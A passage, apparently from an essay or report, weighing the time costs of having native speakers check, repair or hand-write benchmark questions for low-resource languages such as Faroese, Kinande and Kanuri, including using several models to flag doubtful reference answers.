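Repairing an item is worthwhile when it takes less time than finding another good one, as it surely does when only a preposition is missing. Having a second speaker read all 500 questions would add about 17 hours to any of these methods. At FoQA's rate, the second speaker would find errors in only about 12 questions, so rechecking a sample may be enough.

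If the main purpose is to rank models, speakers should check the reference answers first, since wrong ones caused most of the self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Among the FoQA items with an acceptable question, about 11% of the answers were bad. If that rate holds, speakers who checked only the answers would need 19 hours to read about 560 items and get 500 with good answers. Roughly half of the questions would still contain errors. The speakers could next fix the errors that change a question's meaning, then correct the rest before anyone uses the test as a sample of good Faroese.

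Models can help decide which answers to check first. The team could have several unrelated models answer each question and send speakers every item on which at least one model's answer differs from the reference answer. At least one model was right on nearly all of the questions about Colombian law, so this would have flagged almost any wrong reference answer there, along with many correct ones. Speakers should still check a random sample of the items on which every model's answer matches the reference. If they find no errors in 100 of these, the error rate among such items is probably below 3%.

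Given these times, writing items by hand is faster than checking generated ones if fewer than a third of the generated items are usable. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's questions were usable only as often as its simple sentences were grammatical (26% in Kinande and 2% in Kanuri), each usable question would take about 8 minutes of checking in Kinande and 100 minutes in Kanuri.

Generation also takes time to set up. If writing and testing the prompts takes 20 hours, a team that repairs half of the faulty questions breaks even only after about 440 questions, and a team that discards them all breaks even after about 920. Simonsen and colleagues have published their code, which should shorten this work. But six minutes may be too high an estimate for writing a question by hand, since SQuAD's makers suggested about a minute per question. If a speaker who has already read the text can write a question in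 two minutes, a generator saves no time even when all of its questions are correct.
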